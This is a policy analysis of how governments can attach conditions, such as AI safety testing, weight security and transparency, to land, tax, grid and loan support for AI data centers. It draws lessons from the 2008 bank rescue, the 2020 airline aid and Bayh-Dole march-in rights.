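# Attaching safety and public-interest conditions to government support for AI compute

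## What governments give AI data centers, and how a condition works

AI data centers are campuses of buildings that house the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models. The largest draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity and cost tens of billions of dollars. Governments support their construction by leasing out land, speeding up permits, arranging connections to the grid, waiving taxes, and offering loans and grants. A condition is a duty that a company accepts in exchange for this support. The company might promise to hire local workers, to let outside experts test a model for dangerous abilities, or to guard the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model itself.

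A company that dislikes a condition can avoid it by turning down the support, whereas a licensing statute binds every company in its territory. In *Regulating via Conditionality*, Bulfone, Ergen and Maggor (2025) count conditions among the few tools that states still have against companies with great economic power, though they concede that governments find conditions increasingly hard to introduce.

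### Who signs

Several companies usually stand between the owner of the land and the frontier developer, the company that trains AI models at or near the state of the art. The campus in Abilene, Texas, is a well-documented case. The local development corporation reports that Lancium owns the campus, built its first 200-megawatt substation and leases part of the land to the builder Crusoe (DCOA, 2025). Crusoe puts up the buildings in a joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and a small firm called Primary Digital Infrastructure, and JPMorgan lent $7.1 billion for the second phase, as reported in Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing*. Oracle, the cloud operator, rents the buildings, and OpenAI, the frontier developer, uses the machines inside. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the site's computing power equals about a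 million Nvidia H100 chips and that its capital cost is $31.2 billion. Sources differ on who supplies the equipment, so an outsider cannot easily tell which company would have to sign which agreement. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle alone as the owner of the chips, while *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025) describes Oracle and OpenAI as equipping the site together.

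A contract binds only the parties to it. Abilene's development corporation helped Lancium move to the area in 2021. Crusoe announced its plans there in June 2024, without naming a tenant. If the corporation had asked Lancium for safety testing in 2021, it would have had a promise about a still-unknown user from a company that trains no models.

In other deals, too, the government's counterparty is not a frontier developer. The City of Lancaster's *Lancaster CBA Draft* (2025), a draft community benefits agreement for a three-building "AI Hub" in Pennsylvania, is between the city and the limited liability companies that own the sites. According to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), the Army chose two companies in March 2026 for exclusive talks about data centers on its land. They are the investment firm Carlyle, at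 Fort Bliss, and CyrusOne, which is owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage. A landlord also can't freely inspect its tenant's data center. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises that data center leases should restrict access even by landlords and their agents, and notes that tenants often want to keep their identity out of public view.

A government can try to pass a duty down the chain by having the landlord promise to write it into the lease and the tenant promise to write it into its contract with the developer, but each of them has to agree. *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*, a proposal from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, would instead apply limits, disclosure duties and penalties to the ultimate parent company, added up across all its subsidiaries, joint ventures and special purpose vehicles (companies that exist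 to hold a single project). That would cover a firm that uses its own shell companies to avoid the conditions, but not OpenAI at Abilene, because OpenAI is not the parent of Oracle, Crusoe or Lancium.

The companies that use a site can also change. OpenAI planned to expand at Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, then sent that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft partnered with Crusoe on an adjacent 900-megawatt site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). A duty attached to the land would now fall partly on Microsoft, while a duty that OpenAI had signed would have to follow the company to six other sites in five states, most of them with a different builder.

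### The forms of support

Tax exemptions are the simplest kind of government support for data centers. In 2026 Haskell County, Texas, agreed to abate property taxes for a Crusoe data center project whose first phase will cost about $1 billion. The county kept only the part of the tax that services its debt. The agreement contains a recital that the company would not develop the project on that land without the abatement.

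The current example for land is the Army's request of November 19, 2026, for proposals at nine bases. The National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026) describes a 25-year initial lease on which the developer pays at least fair market rent, preferably in kind. The Army's priority is power plants, and it will reject a bid for a data center alone. Since the rent is not below market, the benefit to a tenant has to come from physical security, simpler dealings with local authorities, and room to build its own power generation.

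An executive order of July 2025 covers permits, loans and grants for AI data centers. In it, President Trump told agencies to speed up environmental review for data center projects that cost at least $500 million, add more than 100 megawatts of load, or qualify in other ways. According to PolicyRisk's *President Orders Fast-Pass for AI Data Centers on Uncle Sam's Land* (2025), he also told the Commerce Department to launch an initiative that could include grants, loans and loan guarantees, though the order itself did not award any.

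Grid connection is an unusual form of government support because the utility that provides it is often a private company under public regulation. At Saline Township, Michigan, one of OpenAI's planned sites, DTE Energy will supply all the power for about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, and the project will pay for a battery system. At least three of the seven US sites in the same programme will burn gas on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Epoch AI judges that choices like this probably save time but raise the cost of the facilities, which suggests that a quick connection is valuable to developers.

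### Mazzucato and Rodrik's taxonomy

The economists Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023) define a condition narrowly in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*. The company must do something beyond what the subsidy pays for, such as training workers, that it would normally regard as an extra cost. An export subsidy has no condition if the company only has to export more. By this definition, a data center tax break has a condition if the company must also test the models that run in the data center, but not if it only has to build it.

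They sort conditions along four dimensions. The first is the behaviour the government asks for: access (the public gets the product on fair terms), directionality (the company steers its work toward a public goal), profit-sharing, or reinvestment of profits. The second is whether the terms are fixed for everyone or negotiable. The third is how the two sides share risks and rewards. The fourth is monitoring, meaning measurable criteria and someone to check that they are met. None of their cases concerns AI, but the five duties that come up most often in debates about AI compute fit the scheme fairly well.

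| Condition | Behaviour asked for | Fixed or negotiable | Risk and reward | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Directionality | Negotiable, since test methods keep changing | Developer pays; the public gains lower risk | Easy to see that a test took place, hard to judge its quality |
| Weight security | Directionality | A published standard can fix it | Developer pays and also benefits, since it loses most from theft | Audits and trial break-ins |
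| Transparency | No category of its own | A fixed list of facts and dates | Small cost, apart from trade secrets | Outsiders compare reports with other records |
| Government access | Access | Negotiable | Developer gives up some secrecy; officials gain knowledge | Officials know whether they have access |
| Public compute | Access, with the reward paid in kind | A fixed share of capacity | Operator gives up revenue | Usage records |

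Transparency fits poorly into Mazzucato and Rodrik's framework because they treat reporting mainly as a way to check other promises, while in AI policy it is often what the government wants. Weight security again involves more than one company in the chain. The cloud operator that runs the building and the developer whose staff handle the model can each let the weights leak, and a promise from one does not bind the other.

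The duties also differ in when a government can check them. It can inspect a building's security before it grants any benefit, but it cannot test in advance a model that a company will train three years into a lease. Duties that cover future models need what Bulfone and colleagues call ex-post conditionality, which combines monitoring over time with a threat of sanctions. Bulfone and colleagues also distinguish hard-coded terms, which are explicit and directly checkable, from soft-coded terms, which leave room for adjustment. "Submit each new model for testing 30 days before release" would be hard-coded, while "maintain a testing plan that the agency approves" would be soft-coded and would stay useful longer.

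The taxonomy describes conditions but does not show which ones work. Mazzucato and Rodrik say they did not choose their cases at random or try to measure causal effects. Venugopalan, a former practitioner-in-residence at the Harvard project that produced Rodrik's paper, concludes from the same cases that conditions succeed when they are clear, monitorable and enforced. That is plausible, but a handful of chosen programmes cannot establish it. It is also in tension with the paper's advice to fix the goal and leave the method open, since an open method is harder to check.

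### The acceptance rule

A company will take conditional support only if

V − C > A

V is the value of the support to the company, compared with building without support. It can differ a good deal from what the support costs the government, as with the Army's full-rent land. C is the total cost of the conditions to the company, including staff, delay, lost secrecy, limits on later choices, and the risk of having to repay money. A is the value of the company's best other offer minus the cost of that offer's conditions, or zero if there is no other offer.

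The rule can be rearranged as C < V − A, so a government's conditions must cost the company less than the margin by which its offer beats the next best one. The total size of the support matters much less. If one county offers a $100 million exemption and its neighbour offers $90 million with no conditions, the first county's conditions must cost the company less than $10 million. The recital in the Haskell County agreement rules out building on that land without the abatement, but it leaves open building on someone else's, so it doesn't show that the company had no alternative.

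The Army's experience fits the rule. The Army, the Air Force and other agencies offered land for data centers in 2025, with mixed results. The National Law Review attributes this to developers' wariness of federal leasing restrictions, environmental review and base security when comparable private sites were available. A was therefore high. A may since have fallen. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) cites an August poll in which roughly three in five US adults opposed new data centers in their area, and a base may shield a developer from some local land-use rules. On-site gas similarly limits the conditions a government can attach to a grid connection, because a company will not accept duties that cost it more than the gas plant would.

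C also carries a risk. The NEIS Center's *Industrial Policy Conditionality* warns that poorly designed social conditions can make participation too burdensome, in which case the government gets neither the project nor the duty. When a duty passes down a chain of contracts, the inequality has to hold at every link. For example, a landlord may accept a testing clause that places no burden on it and then find no tenant willing to sign.

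### After the signature

Once a company has its land or money, it compares the cost of keeping its promise, K, with the loss it expects from breaking it, p × L. Here L is the loss if the government acts on the breach, and p is the probability that the government both notices the breach and acts on it. The company complies if p × L > K. Enforcement tools work by raising p or L.

Staged payment holds back part of the support until the company reaches agreed milestones. ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research, pays in phases and can withdraw funding from projects that miss their targets. KfW, the German state development bank, made low-interest loans for efficient buildings and cancelled up to a quarter of the debt on a new building after a technical certification. The borrower had to prove that the building qualified, and had a strong incentive to do so. A low threshold can undo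 this incentive, though. In Scotland's offshore wind leasing, according to Mazzucato and Rodrik, a developer loses its final lease only if it spends less than 25% of what it committed to the supply chain.

A clawback lets the government recover support it has already paid. The CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises US chip factories, has one for recipients that do prohibited research or licensing with certain foreign entities, and the government may recover up to the full amount. AI Now Institute wants clawbacks to be automatic and proportional, with proof from independent records such as payroll data and audited utility invoices. An automatic clause raises p because officials can't choose to forgive a breach, but it also raises C for a company deciding whether to sign. Payroll data and invoices would not show whether a developer had tested a model properly. A clawback against a special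 purpose vehicle recovers only what that vehicle owns, unless the parent company guarantees the debt.

A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares later at a price fixed now, so a government that holds one at $10 gains $20 per share if the share price reaches $30. The government can collect that gain without proving a breach, which makes warrants useful for sharing rewards but poorly suited to punishing anyone. To give the public a share of a frontier developer's gains, the government needs warrants in the developer rather than the data center's builder.

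Termination is the most severe penalty. Under 10 U.S.C. § 2667, the statute behind the Army's offer, military leases generally run for at most five years and the department can revoke them at will, but its secretary may allow a longer term, waive the right to revoke, or both. A 25-year lease needs the longer term, and developers and their lenders have an obvious interest in the waiver. Even if the department keeps the right to revoke, it is hard to use, because closing a site like Abilene would hurt Oracle and the lenders along with whoever broke the promise. L is therefore enormous and p is small. Once a developer has its permit or grid connection, the government has little left to withhold, so it should write duties in early. Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026) sets out the Army's sequence as selection, then a binding term sheet,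 then a lease. The Army's bargaining position is strongest while several bidders are still competing.

Assessing any actual condition therefore requires separate evidence on whether firms will accept it, whether the government will enforce it, and whether the next government will keep it. Only signed agreements, not expressions of interest, can show that firms will accept it. On enforcement, the text of a contract gives L, but p can be estimated only from the record of payments withheld and money recovered. A duty in a signed contract survives an election unless officials choose to waive it, while a duty in an executive order lasts until a president withdraws the order. The answers also affect one another, because a company that expects the next administration to drop a condition will count its cost as low and sign more readily.

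## The 2008 bank rescue and the 2020 airline aid

In October 2008 the US Treasury began buying shares in banks that private investors no longer trusted, and in spring 2020 it began paying the wages of airline workers. Both rescues limited what companies could pay their shareholders and executives, and both gave the government warrants. They left a detailed record of which companies accepted federal conditions, which refused, and how long the conditions lasted once a company could raise money elsewhere.

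### What the banks agreed to

Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a $700 billion fund, on October 3, 2008. The Treasury had planned to spend it on banks' bad mortgage assets, but eleven days later it announced the Capital Purchase Program, which put money into the banks directly. In all, 707 institutions took $204.9 billion (Lawson and Kulam 2021, *US Capital Purchase Program*). The first $125 billion went to nine of the largest banks. Participation was voluntary in law, but officials strongly encouraged all nine to sign together so that investors could not tell the strong banks from the weak ones.

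In return for the money, the Treasury received preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders get anything and normally carry no vote. A bank could take capital equal to between 1% and 3% of its risk-weighted assets (its assets weighted by how likely they are to lose value), up to $25 billion. The dividend rose from 5% a year to 9% after five years. For the first three years, a publicly traded bank needed the Treasury's consent to raise its ordinary dividend or buy back shares, and it could repay the Treasury only by selling new shares worth at least a quarter of the government's investment.

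The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2008) told applicants that the Treasury would also take warrants in every case. According to the law firm Jones Walker (2008), the warrants covered ordinary shares worth 15% of the investment at the market price of the time. A bank that took $10 billion therefore gave the Treasury the right to buy $1.5 billion of its shares.

One further term gave the Treasury a penalty it could use. If a bank missed six quarterly dividends, the Treasury could appoint two directors to its board. *The Carrot and the Stick*, an empirical study of the programme, shows that the number of missed payments drops off sharply after five. Banks evidently disliked the appointments enough to find the money for the sixth dividend. Where the Treasury did appoint directors, bank performance improved and the chief executive's pay fell. In the compliance rule p × L > K, p was high because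 nobody could dispute the number of missed dividends, and L was a loss of control that executives felt personally. Because the threshold was precise, banks also knew they could skip five payments without getting a government director.

### The pay limits of February 2009

The original contracts put only narrow limits on executive pay because the Treasury under President Bush wanted as many banks as possible to join and feared that strict limits would keep them out. A few months later, Congress restricted bonuses and severance pay much more tightly in the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, which President Obama signed on February 17, 2009. Cleary Gottlieb's *Overview of the Executive Compensation Provisions* (2009), a law firm's memo to clients, notes that the new limits applied to banks that had already taken the money as well as to future recipients. The limits lasted as long as the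 government held any investment in the bank other than warrants.

The same law also ended the three-year wait and required the Treasury to accept repayment whether or not the bank had replaced the money from another source, subject only to consultation with the bank's regulator. Congress had therefore made the condition more burdensome but much easier to escape. It probably could not have kept the first change without something like the second, since holding banks for three years to terms they had never agreed to would have been harsh. John Davis, an executive at Iberiabank, complained in an interview cited by DS News that the programme had "really changed significantly from how it started."

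Pay limits that last until a bank repays its government capital can lead the bank to repay sooner. Suppose a bank holds $10 billion of government capital at 5%, and its executives value freedom from the limits at $100 million a year, or 1% of that capital. Without the limits, the bank would wait to repay until private investors offered the same capital for less than 5%. With them, it would repay as soon as investors offered it for less than 6%. Stricter limits would raise that threshold further.

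The large banks left the program quickly. The nine original recipients got their money on October 28, 2008. The Treasury issued its detailed rules on executive pay on June 10, 2009, and a week later five of the nine, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, repaid in full. Bank of America and Wells Fargo followed in December.

Smaller banks could also escape the 2009 pay limits and still receive federal support, because the limits applied only to TARP money. In 2010 the government set up the Small Business Lending Fund, which was separate from TARP and let community banks replace their TARP capital. About $2.2 billion moved across, from 137 banks. They had other reasons to switch, since the dividend they owed the government fell if they lent more to small firms.

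### Did banks repay early to escape the limits?

The most direct evidence comes from *Exiting TARP* (2011), a report by the programme's special inspector general (SIGTARP) on how 13 of the largest recipients left the bank rescue. In November 2009 the Federal Reserve told the big banks still in the programme that they could repay quickly if they issued at least $1 of new ordinary shares for every $2 they returned. Regulators relaxed the rule within weeks, and of the three very large banks that repaid in December, only Citigroup met the original standard. SIGTARP attributes the change partly to pressure from banks that wanted to avoid the programme's pay limits and stigma, and whose executives feared being the last large bank left in it.

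The government also wanted banks to leave the program, however. Treasury officials encouraged them to repay and urged Wells Fargo to speed up its plan. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner told the auditors that pushing firms to raise private capital was part of a deliberate strategy. The pay limits therefore ended early with both sides' agreement, and regulators gave up some of the extra capital they had been trying to obtain.

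Statistical evidence for the pay motive is weaker than the interviews suggest. *Escaping TARP* (Wilson and Wu, 2012) examines how banks' exits from the programme in 2009 related to their size, profitability, capital, bad loans, new private capital and chief executive's 2008 pay. Wilson counts 52 publicly traded banks that left that year. Larger and healthier banks were more likely to leave early, as were those that raised private capital in 2009. Banks with highly paid chief executives were also significantly more likely to leave, the result people usually cite.

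An earlier abstract of the same paper, included in Wilson's list of his own work, *Research on Bank Bailouts and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, supports the opposite conclusion. It reports that chief executives' pay was higher at the banks that left, but that the difference was no longer significant once the authors controlled for the banks' other characteristics. Big banks pay their executives more and also find it easier to sell shares, so it is difficult to separate the two explanations with only a few dozen exits. The result seems to depend on which variables the authors include, so I would not put much weight on it either way.

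Studies of the banks that never joined give firmer support. Boston College summarised a study of 263 publicly traded banks approved for TARP money. Thirty-five turned it down, and these tended to have higher-paid chief executives. They performed as well afterwards as the banks that accepted. Carter, one of the researchers, sees this as a strength of the programme's design, because the pay limits may have deterred banks that did not need help. That makes sense if the aim is to save public money, but it is a serious weakness if the aim is to change how companies behave, because companies strong enough to refuse the money also avoid the conditions.

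The same pattern held among the banks that did join. Seventy-one institutions kept the government's capital for more than five years, but they accounted for less than 1% of it. The limits therefore lasted longest at small, weak banks, where executive pay had never been much of a public concern.

The limits may also have done little to hold pay down while they applied. American Banker's *Some Tarp Banks Used Cash, Stock to Pump Up Exec Pay* compares the 2010 pay of three chief executives. Kelly King of BB&T, which had repaid its aid in June 2009, received $2.65 million. The heads of Huntington and Fifth Third, which stayed in the programme until around the end of 2010, received $3.2 million and $3.7 million. Three cases are weak evidence, but they fit the view of the pay consultant Don Delves, who told the paper that the rules had unintended consequences.

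Damon Silvers was a member of the panel that Congress set up to oversee TARP. In Silvers (2010), he notes that Citigroup's partial repayment in December 2009 freed it from the strictest pay rules, although the Treasury continued to support the bank by holding tens of billions of dollars of its ordinary shares. He considered pay secondary to the stability of the banks.

### What the warrants earned

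The Treasury's warrants remained valid after a bank repaid its aid. JPMorgan Chase returned its $25 billion in June 2009, but the Treasury still had the right to buy its shares and auctioned that right in December for $950 million. By November 2019 the Treasury had earned $8.07 billion from warrants across the whole programme, about 4 cents for each dollar invested, on top of $19 billion in dividends and interest. In total it recovered $226.8 billion on the $204.9 billion it invested.

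If a bank sold enough new shares by the end of 2009, half of its warrants were cancelled, which Wilson calculated could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Most banks that left the rescue in 2009 then bought back their remaining warrants in private negotiations, for $2.856 billion altogether. Wilson found that banks that opened with a low bid paid significantly less, relative to independent estimates of the warrants' value. The Treasury got better prices as it gained experience. An auction depends less on the Treasury's negotiating skill because rival buyers set the price.

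The warrants were better at sharing gains than the pay limits were at changing behaviour. A bank could not end the warrants just by repaying, and they rested on a law that set the same terms for every publicly traded bank. The federal government's recent stakes in companies have a weaker legal basis. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who says the administration acquired them without approval from Congress.

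### What the airlines agreed to

Air travel collapsed in March 2020, and Congress responded with the CARES Act, a $2.2 trillion relief law. Its Payroll Support Program offered up to $32 billion to keep aviation workers employed: $25 billion for passenger airlines, $4 billion for cargo airlines and $3 billion for contractors such as caterers and baggage handlers. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis stresses that Congress designed the program to support workers, not to bail out corporations.

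According to ALPA's *How the Unprecedented Payroll Support Program Saved the Airline Industry*, an account by the pilots' union, the central condition of the airline aid, a ban on involuntary furloughs, came from labour unions, while the airlines backed a $50 billion package with only vague promises about keeping staff. The union has an interest in claiming the credit, but the final law did include the ban.

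Alaska Air, for example, was to receive $992 million, of which $267 million was a loan (TripInfo, 2020). The Treasury got warrants to buy 847,000 shares at $31.61 each, or about $26.8 million of stock. This was a tenth of the loan and less than 3% of the total aid, compared with 15% for the banks.

| Term | Publicly traded banks, 2008 | Alaska Air, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends and buybacks | Treasury consent for dividend increases and buybacks for three years, or until repayment | None until September 30, 2021 |
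| Executive pay | Strict limits from 2009 until repayment | Limits until March 24, 2022 |
| Jobs | No equivalent term | No involuntary furloughs or cuts in pay rates until September 30, 2020 |
| Warrants | Shares worth 15% of the investment | Shares worth about 3% of the aid |

The conditions on airline aid ended on fixed dates, so a company could not shorten the ban on stock buybacks by raising money elsewhere. Congress limited buybacks again two years later, in the CHIPS Act.

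### Jobs kept and jobs cut

The furlough ban applied only to involuntary cuts. The Congressional Research Service's *CARES Act Payroll Support to Air Carriers and Contractors* describes how airlines asked employees to take voluntary leave and offered them packages to resign. An airline could therefore shrink its workforce considerably and still comply. Read literally, the ban on lower pay rates also did not stop airlines from cutting employees' hours.

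Salon (2020) reported that the Treasury's reading of the law let companies collect money for workers they had already laid off. A contractor with 1,000 employees could dismiss 600 of them, then sign an agreement and draw support for a payroll of 1,000 while promising to keep only the remaining 400. Flying Food, a company in Salon's report, said it fully intended to comply with its agreement, and it may well have done so, because the fault was in the terms. A House investigation later criticised several contractors but praised one, G2 Secure Staff, for declining to use the loopholes (FreightWaves, *House committee slams airline contractors for layoffs after COVID aid*). GAO (2024), Congress's auditor, lists among its lessons from the aviation programmes that agencies benefit from developing safeguards before they hand out the money.

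How many jobs the $25 billion for passenger airlines saved depends on what would have happened without it. Kaji (2020), in *More than 70,000 airline jobs in jeopardy as coronavirus relief expires*, reported in August that airlines had warned at least 75,000 employees, a tenth of their workforce, that they might lose their jobs when the ban on job cuts ended. If the ban protected only those jobs, each one cost about $330,000 for six months. If every job in the industry would otherwise have been lost, the cost was about $33,000 each. The actual figure presumably lies between the two, though part of the money was a loan. The warnings are imperfect evidence, because airlines issued them while they and the unions were lobbying for more aid.

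The ban expired on September 30, with passenger numbers still far below normal. In late December Congress provided another $16 billion on the condition that airlines avoid layoffs until the end of March 2021, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Breaking Down the $48 Billion of Airline Industry Payroll Support* (2020). The first payment had covered the cost of keeping surplus staff for six months but had not changed what an airline would choose to do with them.

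### Boeing's refusal

Companies with other sources of money took less of the aid. By October 5, 2020, the Treasury had committed more than 99% of the $25 billion for passenger airlines but just over 20% of the $4 billion for cargo airlines, whose business had held up better.

The CARES Act included $17 billion in loans for businesses important to national security, and observers expected Boeing to be a candidate. The company had just reported a quarterly loss of $641 million, its 737 MAX jets were grounded, and its customers were in crisis. But its chief executive, David Calhoun, had said several times that he did not want to give the government shares in return for a loan. On April 30, 2020, Boeing instead raised $25 billion from private investors in bonds that mature in three to 40 years. AIN's *Boeing Passes on CARES Act Funding With $25B Bond* (2020) reported that the company then said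 it would not seek federal aid "at this time".

Boeing could borrow on that scale partly because of the government. DefenseMirror's *Boeing to Raise $25 Billion in Bonds, Refuse US Government Aid* reprints the company's statement, which attributes the strong demand for its bonds in part to confidence created by the CARES Act and other federal programmes. Boeing had a reason to credit Congress, but the explanation is plausible. The government was offering loans with conditions while its wider measures calmed the bond market without imposing conditions on the companies that benefited. In terms of the acceptance rule, those wider measures raised A, the value of Boeing's best alternative, until the conditional loans offered it no advantage.

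### When a condition ends

The three cases fit the rule C < V − A, but A, the value of the firm's alternative, can change over time. In October 2008 a weak bank had almost no alternative to the Treasury's money, so the government could have asked for a great deal. By the following June the strongest banks could sell shares to private investors, and the pay limits ended when they repaid the government's capital. Boeing was able to raise private money before it signed any aid agreement. The passenger airlines could not replace government aid with private money in 2020, and their jobs condition lasted only as long as the payments that covered its cost.

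Most companies that build AI data centers are closer to Boeing's position than to a failing bank's, because they can borrow privately. Lenders have supplied billions of dollars for single campuses such as the one at Abilene, so a federal loan would probably secure only light conditions, and only while private credit cost more. A collapse in AI investment would give the government back the bargaining power it had in October 2008, although a 2026 resolution opposes AI bailouts.

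Much of the support for data centers also differs from bank capital in that a company can't easily give it back. Banks could repay the Treasury and carry on with the same business, but a developer that gave up its land lease or grid connection would lose the use of the data center. Conditions on that kind of support could last longer, provided that the contract ties them to the use of the site or to a fixed date. A safety-testing duty attached to a loan would need the same protection, since otherwise the developer could end it at any time by refinancing.

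## March-in rights: a federal power that has never been used

Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a university may keep the patent on an invention made with federal research money, but it accepts duties that last as long as the patent does. Unlike a rescued bank, it cannot end these conditions by repaying the Treasury. The agency that paid for the research can also "march in", which means requiring the owner to license the invention to another company. No agency did so in the Act's first 45 years. A government right to inspect an AI site or suspend work there would be a similar power, which officials could use when they judged it necessary.

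### What owners owe, and when an agency can step in

Before 1980 the government often kept the rights to inventions it funded and did little with them. According to McGarey and Levey's *Patents, Products, and Public Health*, companies had licensed only 4% of the more than 28,000 patents the government had obtained this way. Congress expected owners with exclusive rights to do more to turn inventions into products. The Bayh-Dole Act covers universities, other nonprofits and small businesses, and in 1983 President Reagan told agencies to treat larger contractors the same way where the law allowed.

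According to National Law Review's *Government-Funded Inventions and iEdison*, the owner of a federally funded invention must report it to the agency within two months of learning of it from the inventor, decide within two years whether to keep title, and file for a patent within a year of that decision. The patent must state that federal money supported the work, and the government gets a free licence for its own use. An owner that misses these steps can lose the patent. National Law Review's *iEdison* mentions at least one contractor that signed a patent over to the government, though correcting the records in good faith usually settles the matter.

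March-in rights depend on judgment instead of dates. Under the U.S. Code's *March-in rights* section (35 U.S.C. § 203), an agency may require a licence on reasonable terms, or grant one itself if the owner refuses, when it finds that action is necessary on one of four grounds:

- The owner has not taken effective steps toward "practical application" of the invention, or is not expected to within a reasonable time.
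- The owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting a health or safety need.
- Federal regulations require public use of the invention, and the owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting that requirement.
- An exclusive licensee has broken its agreement to manufacture substantially in the United States, or the owner never obtained one.

March-in rights apply to the original recipient, anyone who later acquires the patent, and any exclusive licensee. The duty therefore binds later owners and exclusive licensees even if they never agreed to it, whereas a clause in an ordinary data center lease would not.

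The deadlines for using the power add up to about nine months, not counting any fact-finding. Under *Exercise of march-in rights* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the agency first consults the owner informally, and the owner has 30 days to respond. Within 120 days of consulting, the agency must drop the matter or send a formal notice with its reasons. The owner then has 30 days to object. If it raises a genuine dispute about the facts, an official conducts a fact-finding in which the owner can bring lawyers and confront witnesses. The head of the agency must decide within 90 days of the end of the fact-finding, or of oral argument if that comes later. If the deadline passes, the case lapses and the agency cannot march in on the same facts and reasons again.

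An owner that loses a march-in proceeding has 60 days to petition the Court of Federal Claims. The statute postpones the licence during appeals only when the agency relies on practical application or on public-use regulations, but the implementing regulation postpones it in every case, so even a licence meant to relieve a health emergency has to wait. The Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* notes that the owner could appeal as far as the Supreme Court. It also cites the legal scholars Arti Rai and Rebecca Eisenberg, who object that such delays make little sense for a power meant to meet urgent needs.

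### The petitions

Outsiders can petition an agency to march in. Agencies have refused all of the dozen or so petitions they have received, most of which went to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research.

CellPro, a small biotechnology company in Washington state, sent the first formal march-in petition in March 1997. It made the only device with US approval for separating stem cells from bone marrow before a transplant. Johns Hopkins University held patents on the technique from NIH-funded research. Baxter Healthcare had rights under those patents but was still seeking US approval for its own device. A federal court had found that CellPro infringed the patents. One of the lawyers who signed CellPro's petition was Birch Bayh, the former senator whose name is on the Act.

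NIH refused the petition that August. In *Determination in the Case of Petition of CellPro, Inc*, NIH director Harold Varmus found that Baxter had met the practical application standard, since it was selling its device in Europe, testing it in American hospitals and pursuing US approval. He accepted that patients needed CellPro's device as long as no alternative was on sale, but judged that Hopkins and Baxter were already meeting that need. They had softened their requested injunction so that CellPro could keep selling until three months after regulators approved a licensed alternative. Baxter had also promised to install its own device free wherever CellPro withdrew. NIH left the matter open in case patients lost access.

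Most later petitions concerned price. In late 2003 Abbott Laboratories raised the price of Norvir, an HIV drug that federal money had helped to develop, from $1.71 to $8.57 a day, as CBS News reported. NIH held a public meeting, where Abbott said that its own scientists had invented the drug and that it had invested more than $300 million. In 2004 NIH declined to act because the drug was available to patients, and left drug pricing to Congress. A second petition proposed marching in whenever Americans paid more than patients in other rich countries. NIH (2013) refused again, finding that the petition repeated issues it had decided in 2004 and that a price gap met none of the four grounds.

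In 2016, NIH refused a march-in petition for Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug with an average wholesale price of $129,269 a year. Members of Congress put the price in Japan and Sweden at $39,000. NIH answered that sales were rising and that nothing suggested a shortage. It refused again in 2023, noting, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges, that the drug had treated 200,000 patients over a decade. The health department added that marching in would not lower the price effectively, given the remaining patent life and the length of the proceedings.

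Fabrazyme, a treatment for the rare Fabry disease, was a harder case for the government because Genzyme could not make enough of the drug. A 2010 petition asked for an open licence so that others could make it too. NIH refused because Genzyme was working on the shortage and no competitor was likely to win regulatory approval before Genzyme resolved it. NIH probably read the facts fairly, but by the same reasoning march-in can hardly ever relieve a drug shortage, since a new manufacturer always needs approval.

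### The 2023 attempt to add price

The political argument has centred on the Act's definition of practical application, which requires that the invention's benefits be "available to the public on reasonable terms". Supporters of march-in argue that an extreme price is not a reasonable term. The Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* describes both this view and the opposing one, that a product on the market meets the definition whatever its price.

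In January 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes the Bayh-Dole regulations, proposed to bar march-in based on price alone. It dropped that provision under President Biden, and in December 2023 it published a draft framework that let agencies consider price. According to GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026), agencies could weigh price when judging practical application and when a company exploited a health or safety need, for instance by suddenly raising prices after a disaster. The draft was nonbinding and did not define an unreasonable price. Three of its eight worked examples concerned drugs, and none of those three discussed price as a reason to march in.

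About 91% of the 51,762 comments that GAO analysed supported the draft. That figure means little, because 98% of the comments followed templates, and one template produced 42,587 of them. Among the 1,022 individually written comments, support was about 64%. All 52 universities that commented opposed the draft. They argued that if an agency might later object to a price, companies would avoid licensing federally funded inventions, and investors would avoid companies that did license them.

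The simpler, legal objection is that § 203 never mentions price. C-IP2's *Comment by 22 Scholars and Former Officials on Bayh Dole Guidance Framework* (2024), from an intellectual property centre at George Mason University, makes this point, as Bayh and his co-sponsor Robert Dole did in the Washington Post in 2002. A statement by two sponsors 22 years after the vote is weak evidence of what Congress intended, and "reasonable terms" could naturally include price, but the absence of the word does favour the opponents.

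Some evidence supports the universities' prediction. From 1990 to 1995, NIH put a "reasonable price" clause in its research agreements with companies. The *Bayh Dole FAQ* (2024) from Research!America, a group that lobbies for research funding, says NIH withdrew the clause after companies became much less willing to work with its scientists. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but the episode fits the acceptance rule. Companies still accept march-in rights, which are potentially much harsher, presumably because they expect no agency to use them.

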